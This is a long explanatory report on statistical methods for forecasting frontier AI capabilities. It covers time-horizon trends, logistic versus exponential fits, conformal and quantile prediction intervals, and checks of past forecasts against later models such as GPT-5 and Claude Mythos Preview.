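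This objection weakens claims about "AI capability" in general more than it weakens a safety allowance. Rescaling can't change whether the next model's measured horizon stays below 24 hours, because every rescaling preserves order. But an allowance stated as a multiple also assumes that growth and scatter will be about as large at longer horizons as they were at shorter ones. If the relation between task length and difficulty changes, an allowance calculated from shorter tasks could be much too small.

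### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Growth in AI capability depends on inputs that can't keep multiplying at the present rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this constraint to forecast time horizons. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows at half the rate, the horizon does too.

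They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The trend showed signs of levelling off at the top, and the authors do not consider the test decisive.

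OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI systems reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% success is seven years. These dates are extrapolated from the older, slower trend, so the length of the delay is more informative than the dates. The projected trend bends to a lower growth rate but has no ceiling. The projection assumes that compute remains the bottleneck, which would no longer be true if AI systems could speed up algorithmic research without more compute.

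In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 of METR's frontier models and put its midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. However, they measured error in the time horizon itself, while METR's fit minimizes error in the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 10% error on GPT-5's horizon counts several times as much as a 100% error on GPT-4's, so the latest few models largely determine the curve.

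Later models have exceeded the ceiling of that logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is below about 4.6 hours. METR's larger task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and adjusting for this raises the bound to about 7 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

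Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, and they prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep rising steeply until the last one levels off. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid growth in November 2026, so the plateau is at least late. Ge and colleagues present their curves as an alternative that deserves consideration, and say the data cannot rule out either view.

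Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a different sceptical argument, using OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This suggests that the trend on clean, checkable tasks overstates progress on messier work, but it is weaker evidence that the trend itself will flatten.

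### Betting on continuation

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must end but says this doesn't help anyone predict when. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilize, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installation was about to level off, but both trends continued. Airspeed records did level off, but only after several new generations of engine had each replaced one that was nearing its limits. Alexander argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it, with calculations of data centre growth and algorithmic progress.

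Alexander recommends that someone with no such explanation use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest form of the law, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. Counted from 2019, AI progress has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within two more is 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within six months is about 7%.

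These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last change in the trend, and if the pace changed in April 2024, the present trend is less than three years old. The chance of another change is then about 43% within two years and 16% within six months. That change could also be an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that many people expect time horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because the planning and error correction needed for weeks-long tasks should also work for months-long ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that METR's measure does not yet provide good support for such growth.

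Whitfill and colleagues provide the mechanism Alexander demands. Spending on compute should slow before horizons do, which gives forecasters some warning that they would not get from a curve fitted only to past horizons. For a forecast of the next model, the better default is therefore to assume that the trend will continue, unless an input has already slowed or the measure is close to a known ceiling.

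### Six months ahead and three years ahead

How much the choice of curve matters depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The table shows forecasts from four curves fitted to the same six METR models. In the quadratic fit, the logarithm of the horizon follows a parabola, so growth accelerates.

| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Logistic, 50-hour ceiling | Logistic, 500-hour ceiling | Log-linear | Quadratic |
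|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 hours | 13 hours | 13 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 year | 21 hours | 31 hours | 33 hours | 200 hours |
| 2 years | 41 hours | 149 hours | 209 hours | 13,000 hours |
| 3 years | 48 hours | 365 hours | 1,325 hours | 1.8 million hours |

Six months ahead, even the 50-hour ceiling lowers the forecast by only about 15%. The log-linear fit's 95% prediction interval extends a factor of 5 in each direction, so possible levelling off hardly matters. Three years ahead, the log-linear forecast is 27 times the forecast with a 50-hour ceiling, which now falls below the prediction interval even though the interval has widened to a factor of 13 in each direction.

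Upward curvature affects the forecast much sooner. The quadratic forecast is 2.7 times the log-linear one after only six months, because the curve is already steeper when the data end. But six models are too few to establish this curvature. The estimate is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and much of it comes from the two GPT-4 versions, which have nearly equal horizons. METR's March 2026 test of the early Claude Mythos Preview does not distinguish between the fits either, because its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes both the log-linear forecast of about 9 hours and the quadratic forecast of about 18.

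For a score with a known cap, the choice can matter at the very next release, as the impossible 150% forecast showed.

### Combining the curves

Model averaging gives each curve a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The chance that the next model exceeds some level is then the weighted average of the chances under the separate curves. If curve k has weight wₖ, forecast μₖ and forecast variance σₖ², the variance of the combined forecast is

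Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the weighted average forecast. The first sum is the uncertainty that remains if one of the curves is right. The second is the disagreement between curves, which a single-curve interval leaves out.

For a model released six months after Claude Opus 4.5, the log-linear fit gives a 95% upper prediction bound of 45 hours, and the quadratic fit gives about 250. Averaging them with a 10% weight on the quadratic gives a bound of about 63 hours, and a 25% weight gives about 95. The bound is therefore sensitive to a weight that the data hardly determine. Stacking and similar methods choose weights by predictive success, but leaving out observations at random mostly tests a curve between dates that the data already cover, so later releases are a better test of a forecast.

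A developer can avoid choosing weights for the plausible curves by using the highest bound among them. The developer then doesn't have to decide whether growth will level off, because a plateau only lowers the bound. Logistic fits with ceilings of 50 and 500 hours give bounds of about 25 and 41 hours, both below the log-linear fit's 45 hours, so the developer would use the log-linear bound.

The rule's weakness is that someone can always propose a steeper curve. The 250-hour bound is so high mainly because six points give a poor estimate of the curvature, so it reflects a lack of data more than a forecast of explosive growth. A developer using the rule needs a test of which curves are plausible, such as how well they predicted models released after the fit. For 5 February 2026, the quadratic predicts about 13 hours and the line about 7.5. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is closer to the quadratic,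 but Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 6.4, is closer to the line.

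## Scaling experiments and leaderboards that test prediction intervals

Checking whether 95% prediction intervals contain the actual score 95% of the time takes dozens of test cases, more than frontier releases yet supply. Researchers can get enough cases by training hundreds of small models or by collecting the scores of thousands of open models from public leaderboards. They can then leave some models out of the fit, compute prediction intervals for those models' scores, and count how many scores fall inside.

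### Holding back the largest training runs

In a scaling experiment, researchers train many models with one method, vary their size and training data, and fit a formula for the loss. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, did this with nine grids of training runs. They trained four grids themselves, covering two kinds of image classifier, a physics simulator and small language models that learn from simple stories. The other five came from published studies of language models and contain 35 to 400 runs each. Their formula is

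L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training examples including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. E is the lowest achievable loss, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms in h stand for a model that is too small, one that has trained too briefly, and one that has memorized too little data.

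On each grid, Bryant and Liu held back roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the loss of the missing runs. They repeated the test with the runs that had the most distinct data. Their formula beat five older ones in 16 of the 18 tests. On 245 runs from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, its typical error for the runs with the most compute was 0.8%. On the story models, its error was about 20%, while an older formula's was 8%. Because a formula that predicts very well on other grids can fail on a new one, Bryant and Liu recommend attaching an interval to each prediction.

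### Turning past errors into an interval

Researchers can compute an interval by refitting the formula to bootstrap samples of the runs, much as METR bootstraps its tasks. Bryant and Liu warn that this understates the uncertainty about a new run because, like a confidence interval on a trend, it leaves out the scatter of individual runs. If the formula has the wrong shape, the refits also share much the same error, so their predictions can agree closely and all be wrong.

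Conformal prediction builds the interval from errors on runs that were left out of the fit. Bryant and Liu's version works as follows:

1. Put the runs in order of compute, or of whatever quantity the forecast will extend.
2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40% of runs.
3. Predict the loss of every run above that cut-off. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss.
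4. Raise the cut-off by five percentage points and repeat, stopping after 85%.
5. Pool all the errors and rank them. For a 90% interval, find the two values that leave 5% of the errors in each tail.
6. Predict the new run, and use the two values to set the limits on either side of the prediction.

A positive error means that a run had a lower loss than predicted, so the upper tail of the errors is the one that matters for a safety allowance. If the cutoff in that tail is 0.04 and the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for the new run, the interval extends down to 2.00 × e^(−0.04), or 1.92.

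The method assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of their errors is equally likely. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the formula doesn't have to be right, since a bad formula produces large errors and therefore a wide interval.

### Why a 95% bound takes 19 cases

The earlier figure of 19 past models, for a 95% bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution, follows from exchangeability alone. Suppose a forecaster has n calibration errors and is about to observe one more. The new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it does not exceed the k-th smallest old error is

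k / (n + 1)

A 95% upper bound requires k/(n + 1) to be at least 0.95. Since k can't exceed n, the number of old errors, n must be at least 0.95(n + 1), which gives n ≥ 19. With 19 cases, the bound is the largest error so far. With 18, even the largest error gives only 18/19, or 94.7%, so no finite bound reaches 95% without an assumption about the shape of the tail.

The limit rises quickly with the stated probability. It also rises if a developer wants confidence in the particular bound it has computed, as with the tolerance bounds of classical regression. If errors are independent, a bound set at the largest of n past errors has a 0.95ⁿ chance of covering less than 95% of future cases, or 38% with 19 errors.

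| Stated coverage of the upper bound | Cases for coverage on average | Cases for 95% confidence in this one bound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

A bound that must hold for several releases requires even more cases. The chance that none of the next five errors exceeds the largest of n past errors is n/(n + 5), so a 95% chance requires 95 past cases.

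Bryant and Liu's procedure uses the same runs repeatedly, which complicates counting cases. With 220 runs available for fitting, about the number left in the Chinchilla grid, the ten cut-offs produce some 825 errors from 132 different runs. One unusually good run near the top can enter the pool ten times. The formula k/(n + 1) assumes each case counts once, so the 90% label on these intervals is approximate. On the smallest grid, with 35 runs, the first fit would have to estimate eight constants from about a dozen runs.

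### Calibrating in the direction of the forecast

Holding out runs at random is simpler, but a run chosen this way usually has neighbours on both sides, so predicting it is interpolation, while forecasting is extrapolation. The two kinds of error are not exchangeable. For the story models, Bryant and Liu's formula missed randomly chosen runs by about 8% and the most expensive runs by about 20%, so an interval calibrated on the random runs would have been far too narrow for the most expensive ones. On four of the nine grids, the errors for the most expensive runs were no larger than those for random ones, but a forecaster can't know beforehand whether a new grid will be like those four.

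Even when errors are measured by extrapolating to larger runs, those extrapolations may be shorter or longer than the one being forecast. Bryant and Liu pool short and long extrapolations, so their interval has the same percentage width for a run just beyond the data as for one far beyond it. They also predicted the loss of seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Two formulas came close and had narrow intervals, while the Chinchilla formula predicted too high a loss and had a wider interval. Seven runs are too few to measure coverage, and they provide little evidence about a tenfold jump in compute.

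A narrow experiment may contain no information at all about some directions. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied experiments that keep the ratio of training text to model size fixed. The Chinchilla formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

If D = kN in every run and the two exponents are nearly equal, this becomes

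L ≈ (A + Bk^(−α)) / N^α + E

The data then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. Many pairs of values fit the existing runs equally well but give different predictions for a model trained with a different ratio. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs with freely varying ratios predicted held-out runs better than designs with fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. Kricheli and colleagues propose a test that 13 of 24 published designs failed, although they regard most of those fits as weak rather than unusable.

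The record of frontier models has a similar weakness because compute, algorithms and training methods have all improved together. A trend fitted to release dates can therefore look precise without showing what would happen if only one of them sped up.

### Intervals for leaderboard scores

Loss is an indirect measure of what a model can do. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) built intervals for benchmark scores instead. They used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, covering 12 benchmarks and 285 models from 170 families. A family is a set of models that share a design and training method but differ in size.

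Their statistical model gives each family its own level on four skills, such as mathematics and instruction following. Skill then rises with a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Each benchmark draws on the skills in different proportions, and actual scores scatter around the expected score μ with variance

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

where φ is a constant for each benchmark. The scatter is therefore largest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards either limit. With φ = 99, for example, the standard deviation is 5 points at an expected score of 50% and 3 points at 90%.

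Cai and colleagues build an interval by simulating many possible scores. Each simulation draws a plausible set of values for the fitted constants, then a plausible level for the family, and then a score with random scatter. The prediction interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

The test covered about ten models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, for which the fit included only smaller members of the same family. Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed score, which is encouraging but imprecise evidence. Ten models and 12 benchmarks give at most 120 scores, of which about six should fall outside their intervals. But a model that beats its forecast on one benchmark will often beat it on others, so the effective number of tests is probably closer to ten than to 120, too few to tell 95% coverage from 85%.

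Most of the intervals were narrow, except those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Scores on both rise unevenly with model size, so size is a weak predictor of the next model's score.

Cai and colleagues then tested what makes the intervals wide by fixing the constants and family levels at their average estimates, which left only the random scatter of scores. The intervals stayed almost as wide, so most of the uncertainty comes from this scatter rather than from estimation error. Collecting data on another hundred families would barely narrow the intervals, as the standard regression formulas predict when data are plentiful.

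Because the prediction intervals consist mainly of intrinsic scatter, they are also fairly robust to errors in the smaller component, the uncertainty in the fitted constants. In simulations with 200 families, most 95% confidence intervals for these constants had about the right coverage, but one contained the true value only 53% of the time. Such an error would make a claim about that constant unreliable but would affect a prediction interval much less.

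When Cai and colleagues let the scatter depend on a model's size and training data, some intervals became narrower and others wider. A single φ per benchmark had evidently made the intervals too wide for some models and too narrow for others. One pooled s causes the same problem in a trend of time horizons.

Predictions were less accurate in a separate comparison that left out the test models' entire families, including their smaller versions. The average error was about 7 points, ranging from 1 point on Winogrande, a test of everyday language, to 11 on BBH, a set of logic and language puzzles. A formula based on compute alone was off by 14 points. The intervals' good record applies to larger versions of known models, but a frontier model built with a new method is more like a new family.

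### Fitting the upper edge directly

Quantile regression estimates the top of the range, which is what a safety allowance needs, without first fitting an average. Ordinary least squares finds the centre of the data because it penalizes a miss equally in both directions. Quantile regression penalizes the two directions differently. If u is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty for quantile τ is

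τu if u is positive, and (τ − 1)u if u is negative

With τ = 0.98, a score one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss, and a score one point below adds 0.02. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.98 per point for each model above it and increases the loss by 0.02 per point for each model below. These effects balance when 2% of models are above the curve, so the curve with the lowest loss estimates the 98th percentile. Because the curve follows the edge of the data, it can move farther from the average where scores vary more, without assuming that the scatter is constant or normally distributed.

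Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, applied a slightly smoothed version of this method to about 5,000 existing leaderboard models and 2,000 that they tested themselves. They wanted to know what score developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute after all the later stages of training. Their curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute:

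q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score and y₀ + L is the ceiling. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated 98th percentile score is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA.

To test whether the curves hold for later models, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against models from the next. Coverage for the S-shaped curves differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Overall coverage was within two points of the target on four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MuSR and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro).

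A two-point shortfall in coverage doubles the risk that a developer thought it had accepted. Only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the curve, but at 96% coverage, 4% do.

Mathematics was the clear exception. More models than intended beat the earlier curve on MATH, especially between the first two periods, and the upper edge kept rising at the same amount of compute. IFEval drifted the same way, but less. A likely reason is that scores on these two benchmarks depend heavily on what developers do after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Better post-training methods can therefore raise mathematics scores without more pretraining compute. In this respect, the software and research tasks that developers worry about are probably more like mathematics than like tests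 of knowledge.

Quantile regression also needs a lot of data. In a hundred models, only about two should lie above the 98th percentile, and those few determine where the curve goes. With 13 models, a straight line fitted this way would pass through two of the highest points with none above it, and it would not allow for the chance that the next model is more extreme.

### Using these methods at the frontier

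Each study tested an easier forecast than the one a frontier developer has to make. Bryant and Liu predicted the results of larger runs that used the same method, and they caution that their fitted constants apply to only one architecture and training recipe. Zhang and colleagues predicted the results of later models that used newer methods, but only at amounts of compute that earlier models had covered. The next frontier model will often use both more compute and a new recipe, and neither study shows how reliable prediction intervals are in that case.

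The small sample also limits a conformal bound for the frontier. Epoch AI's fit to ECI scores includes 13 reasoning models. Fitting a trend line to the first five and then forecasting each later model's score from its predecessors would give eight errors. The largest error gives an upper bound with 8/9, or 89%, coverage. A 95% bound needs 19 errors, which would take another 11 frontier releases, or about 16 months at the pace of early 2026. An allowance that has to last six months should be calibrated on six-month forecasts, but the period since the first reasoning model contains at most three that don't overlap, and the largest of their errors gives only a 75% bound.

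Developers have far more data on their own small training runs, so they could build well-tested intervals for pretraining loss. But these intervals would leave out the gains from reinforcement learning and other later training. Outsiders can't do even that much, because the formulas of Cai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues require a model's size, training data or compute, which developers of frontier models often keep secret. Outsiders therefore have to rely on release dates.

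The leaderboards could still help estimate the scatter, since a dozen frontier models are too few to estimate it well. A forecaster could start with the scatter among open models and adjust it as frontier results arrive. The starting estimate would be rough, because open models come from developers with very different skills and budgets.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of training recipe would show up as too many models above the old curve. At the frontier, this pattern would be slow to emerge. With eight releases a year and independent misses, a bound with true 95% coverage has a 34% chance of at least one miss in a year. If a new recipe cut the coverage to 90%, that chance would rise only to 57%, so a developer could easily go a year without noticing that the risk of a miss on each release had doubled.

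## Forecasts checked against later models

Leaderboards contain thousands of scores, but only a handful of frontier forecasts have reached their target dates. Most of those forecasts were a single number or had a confidence interval, so it is more useful to check whether a proper prediction interval would have contained the actual result.

### Scoring an interval

Coverage alone is a poor score. A forecaster can reach 100% by predicting that the next model's time horizon will be between one second and one century. Rewarding narrow intervals alone would encourage false confidence. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u with a stated miss rate α, and an outcome y, it is

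(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of width. Suppose one forecaster gives 4 to 16 hours, which is two doublings wide, and another gives 2 to 32 hours, which is four. If the next model reaches 12 hours, the intervals score 2 and 4. If it reaches 20 hours, the narrow interval misses by about a third of a doubling and scores about 15, while the wide one still scores 4.

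The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the quantile-regression penalties for the interval's two ends, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the percentiles they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and Nguyen and Fithian used several to compare their time horizons with METR's.

A short run of hits is weak evidence that prediction intervals are well calibrated. If an interval labeled 95% covers only 80% of outcomes, it still has a 33% chance of five hits out of five. At a true coverage of 90%, the chance is 59%. Rejecting 80% coverage at the usual 5% level takes 14 hits in a row. One miss in five is also weak evidence of poor calibration, since correct 95% intervals produce at least one miss 23% of the time. Two or more misses are stronger evidence, since correct intervals produce them only about 2% of the time. These figures assume independent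 forecasts, but forecasts from one trend line usually err in the same direction.

### Benchmark forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast frontier benchmark scores. The simplest methods fit an S-curve directly to release date or training compute. The others first fit a straight line from date or compute to an intermediate measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. One measure was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. The other was the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible.

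The six routes were tested on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models were sorted by release date into four equal groups. Each route was fitted to the oldest group to predict the next, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on (an expanding window). The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
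|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best route went from date to principal component to benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route for their actual forecasts, replacing the principal component with Elo, because almost all frontier models have Elo ratings. This route had a typical error of 9.5 points, which would imply a 95% interval of about plus or minus 19 points if the errors were normal and centred on zero. That interval is probably too narrow for a forecast of almost a year, since some of the test windows lasted only two months and contained very few frontier models.

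The forecasts covered two tests of AI agents, SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and Cybench (cybersecurity exercises). The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench for models in a simple agent program, and 87% and 66% for models in the best publicly known programs. The program can make a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple program and 62% in the best public one.

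By January 2026, the best-known SWE-bench Verified result was the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low. This error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest, so a prediction interval based on the backtest errors would easily have included the actual result. However, the interval would not have given a useful upper limit, because 19 points above 87% is more than 100%.

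The other forecasts are harder to score. The 54% and 55% forecasts apply to one simple program, so results from other programs don't test them. Cybench results also depend on the number of attempts. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about ten points above the 66% forecast. That result allowed ten attempts per task, so it doesn't clearly show that the forecast was too low.

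Pimpale and colleagues gave no intervals for these scores, but they used 10,000 bootstrap samples to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the dates at which performance would reach a fixed level. As described, the bootstrap shows how the fitted curve's crossing date varies with the data. The paper doesn't mention adding the scatter of a new model around the curve, so the intervals describe uncertainty in the fit. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best programs, the central date was March 2026 and the interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so the central date was nearly right, but the interval was 23 months wide, which made it easy for the actual date to fall inside.

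A bolder forecast for the same benchmark did worse. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, predicted a best score of 85% by the end of August. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score was about 75% after GPT-5's release that month, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. The ten-point miss would also fall within an interval of plus or minus 19 points.

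### A line drawn before reasoning models

Ho and colleagues tested their index, the basis of the ECI, by extrapolating the frontier trend from the start of September 2024. Models released over the following year scored above the line, but the researchers described the forecast as only slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen what they considered the worst possible date, just as reasoning models arrived. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

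The miss looks larger when converted into time horizons. On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025. At 0.35 units a year, the paper's estimate for the period before April 2024, the frontier would have reached only about 2.2 by August 2025. At the paper's average of 0.55 units a year, it would have reached about 2.4. GPT-5 scored 0.44 and 0.22 units above these projections. By the paper's conversion, GPT-5's time horizon was between two and five times as long as forecast.

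A 95% prediction interval would probably have missed GPT-5 or barely contained it, because the interval would have allowed for scatter around the trend but not for the change in the trend itself. Non-reasoning models scattered around their line by about 2 ECI points, or roughly 0.08 on the original scale. With about ten models, the interval would have extended about 0.25 above the line on that scale. GPT-5 was at best near that limit and at worst far above it.

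Detecting such a change sooner could limit the damage. In simulations, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months under realistic conditions. But the same procedure raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration.

### Twenty-four hits out of twenty-four

The strongest coverage record belongs to a forecast of the number of AI models rather than their capabilities. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, divided it among models of different sizes, and counted those above a given threshold. When they ran the method for 2020 to 2023, all 24 actual counts fell within its 90% intervals.

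The test is easier than it looks because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years it was predicting. In four of the 24 cases, the interval ran from zero to zero and the count was zero. The other 20 cases are not independent, since a year with many models above one threshold tends to have many above the next. If they were, correct 90% intervals would contain the actual count in all 20 cases only 12% of the time, so the perfect record is some evidence that the intervals are too wide. For 2023, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 5 to 35, and the actual number was 11.

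The count for 2024 is a better test because the fit excluded that year's data. Kumar and Manning predicted 18 to 27 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI counted 24. But they had still given the method the actual size of 2024's largest model.

### New models on METR's chart

Kwa and colleagues published METR's trend line in March 2025, and METR added the first new frontier model, o3, within a month, on 16 April. For the first task suite, METR (2026) lists a time horizon of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous leader, and 94 minutes for o3. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on the trend line, a seven-month doubling time would have put o3 at about 66 minutes, and its measured time horizon was about 1.4 times that.

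o3 alone was little reason to change the forecast. Its gap from the trend line, a factor of 1.4, is half a doubling, which is less than one standard deviation of the scatter in the six-model example. A prediction interval would easily have included o3. Some readers took the gap as a sign that METR had overfitted the line, because earlier models had fallen so close to it.

The table continues the check with version 1.1 data, using an expanding-window test that starts from the six models used earlier. Each row gives both 95% intervals for the named model, computed with the standard formulas from a line fitted to the models released before it. The fit for the last row includes Claude Opus 4.6 at its corrected value of 12 hours.

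| New model | Models in the fit | Forecast | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes to 25 hours | 5 minutes to 83 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 5 hours | 1.4 to 18 hours | 37 minutes to 41 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 7.5 hours | 3.2 to 17 hours | 1.6 to 34 hours | 14.5 hours, later 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 12 hours | 6 to 24 hours | 3 to 45 hours | at least 16 hours |

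The measured values all fall inside both the prediction intervals and the confidence intervals. In doublings, the four prediction intervals have a combined width of 24 and the confidence intervals 15, so the confidence intervals have the better interval score so far. A single value 18% outside its confidence interval would erase that lead, because the score penalizes distance outside an interval 40 times as heavily as width. Four cases are too few to detect an interval that is too narrow.

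The test also slightly favors the forecaster, because it uses version 1.1 values for GPT-5 and earlier models, which METR produced only in January 2026. All four models exceeded the forecast. If high and low misses were equally likely and independent, this would happen one time in 16. Faster growth could explain it, but so could METR's preference for testing models that advance the frontier.

Measurement noise makes the last two rows less certain than they look. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had been released two months earlier and was the previous leader, but that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artifact. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview reaches 55 hours, above the forecast's upper limit of 45, so that result is not enough to determine whether the forecast held.

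Two forecasts of Claude Mythos's time horizon, both based on general capability scores, differ by more than a factor of five. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) related capability scores to time horizons for 14 reasoning models and predicted 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, converted Mythos's jump in ECI into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, applied them to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and got 87 hours.

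METR's estimate matches the first forecast, and its upper limit is well below the second. The 87-hour forecast started from a single noisy measurement of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, so any error in that measurement carried over in full. Fitting a line through 14 models averages out much of that noise. The exact match is still partly luck, because METR's estimate is itself noisy.

Whether a model is off trend also depends on the measure. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a chart by Ramez Naam in which Mythos is not far off the ECI trend, even though it stood out on METR's chart. A developer using the ECI would have had less reason to think its allowance was too small.

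### Forecasters who had to revise

Individual forecasters have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month. Extrapolating METR's original trend line would have given about 1.6 hours, which is much closer.

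A year later, the error was in the opposite direction. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, similarly corrected a forecast after one month. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median because growth might have sped up. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

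Cotra didn't take the noisy 12-hour figure literally and found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It no longer seemed plausible to Cotra that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

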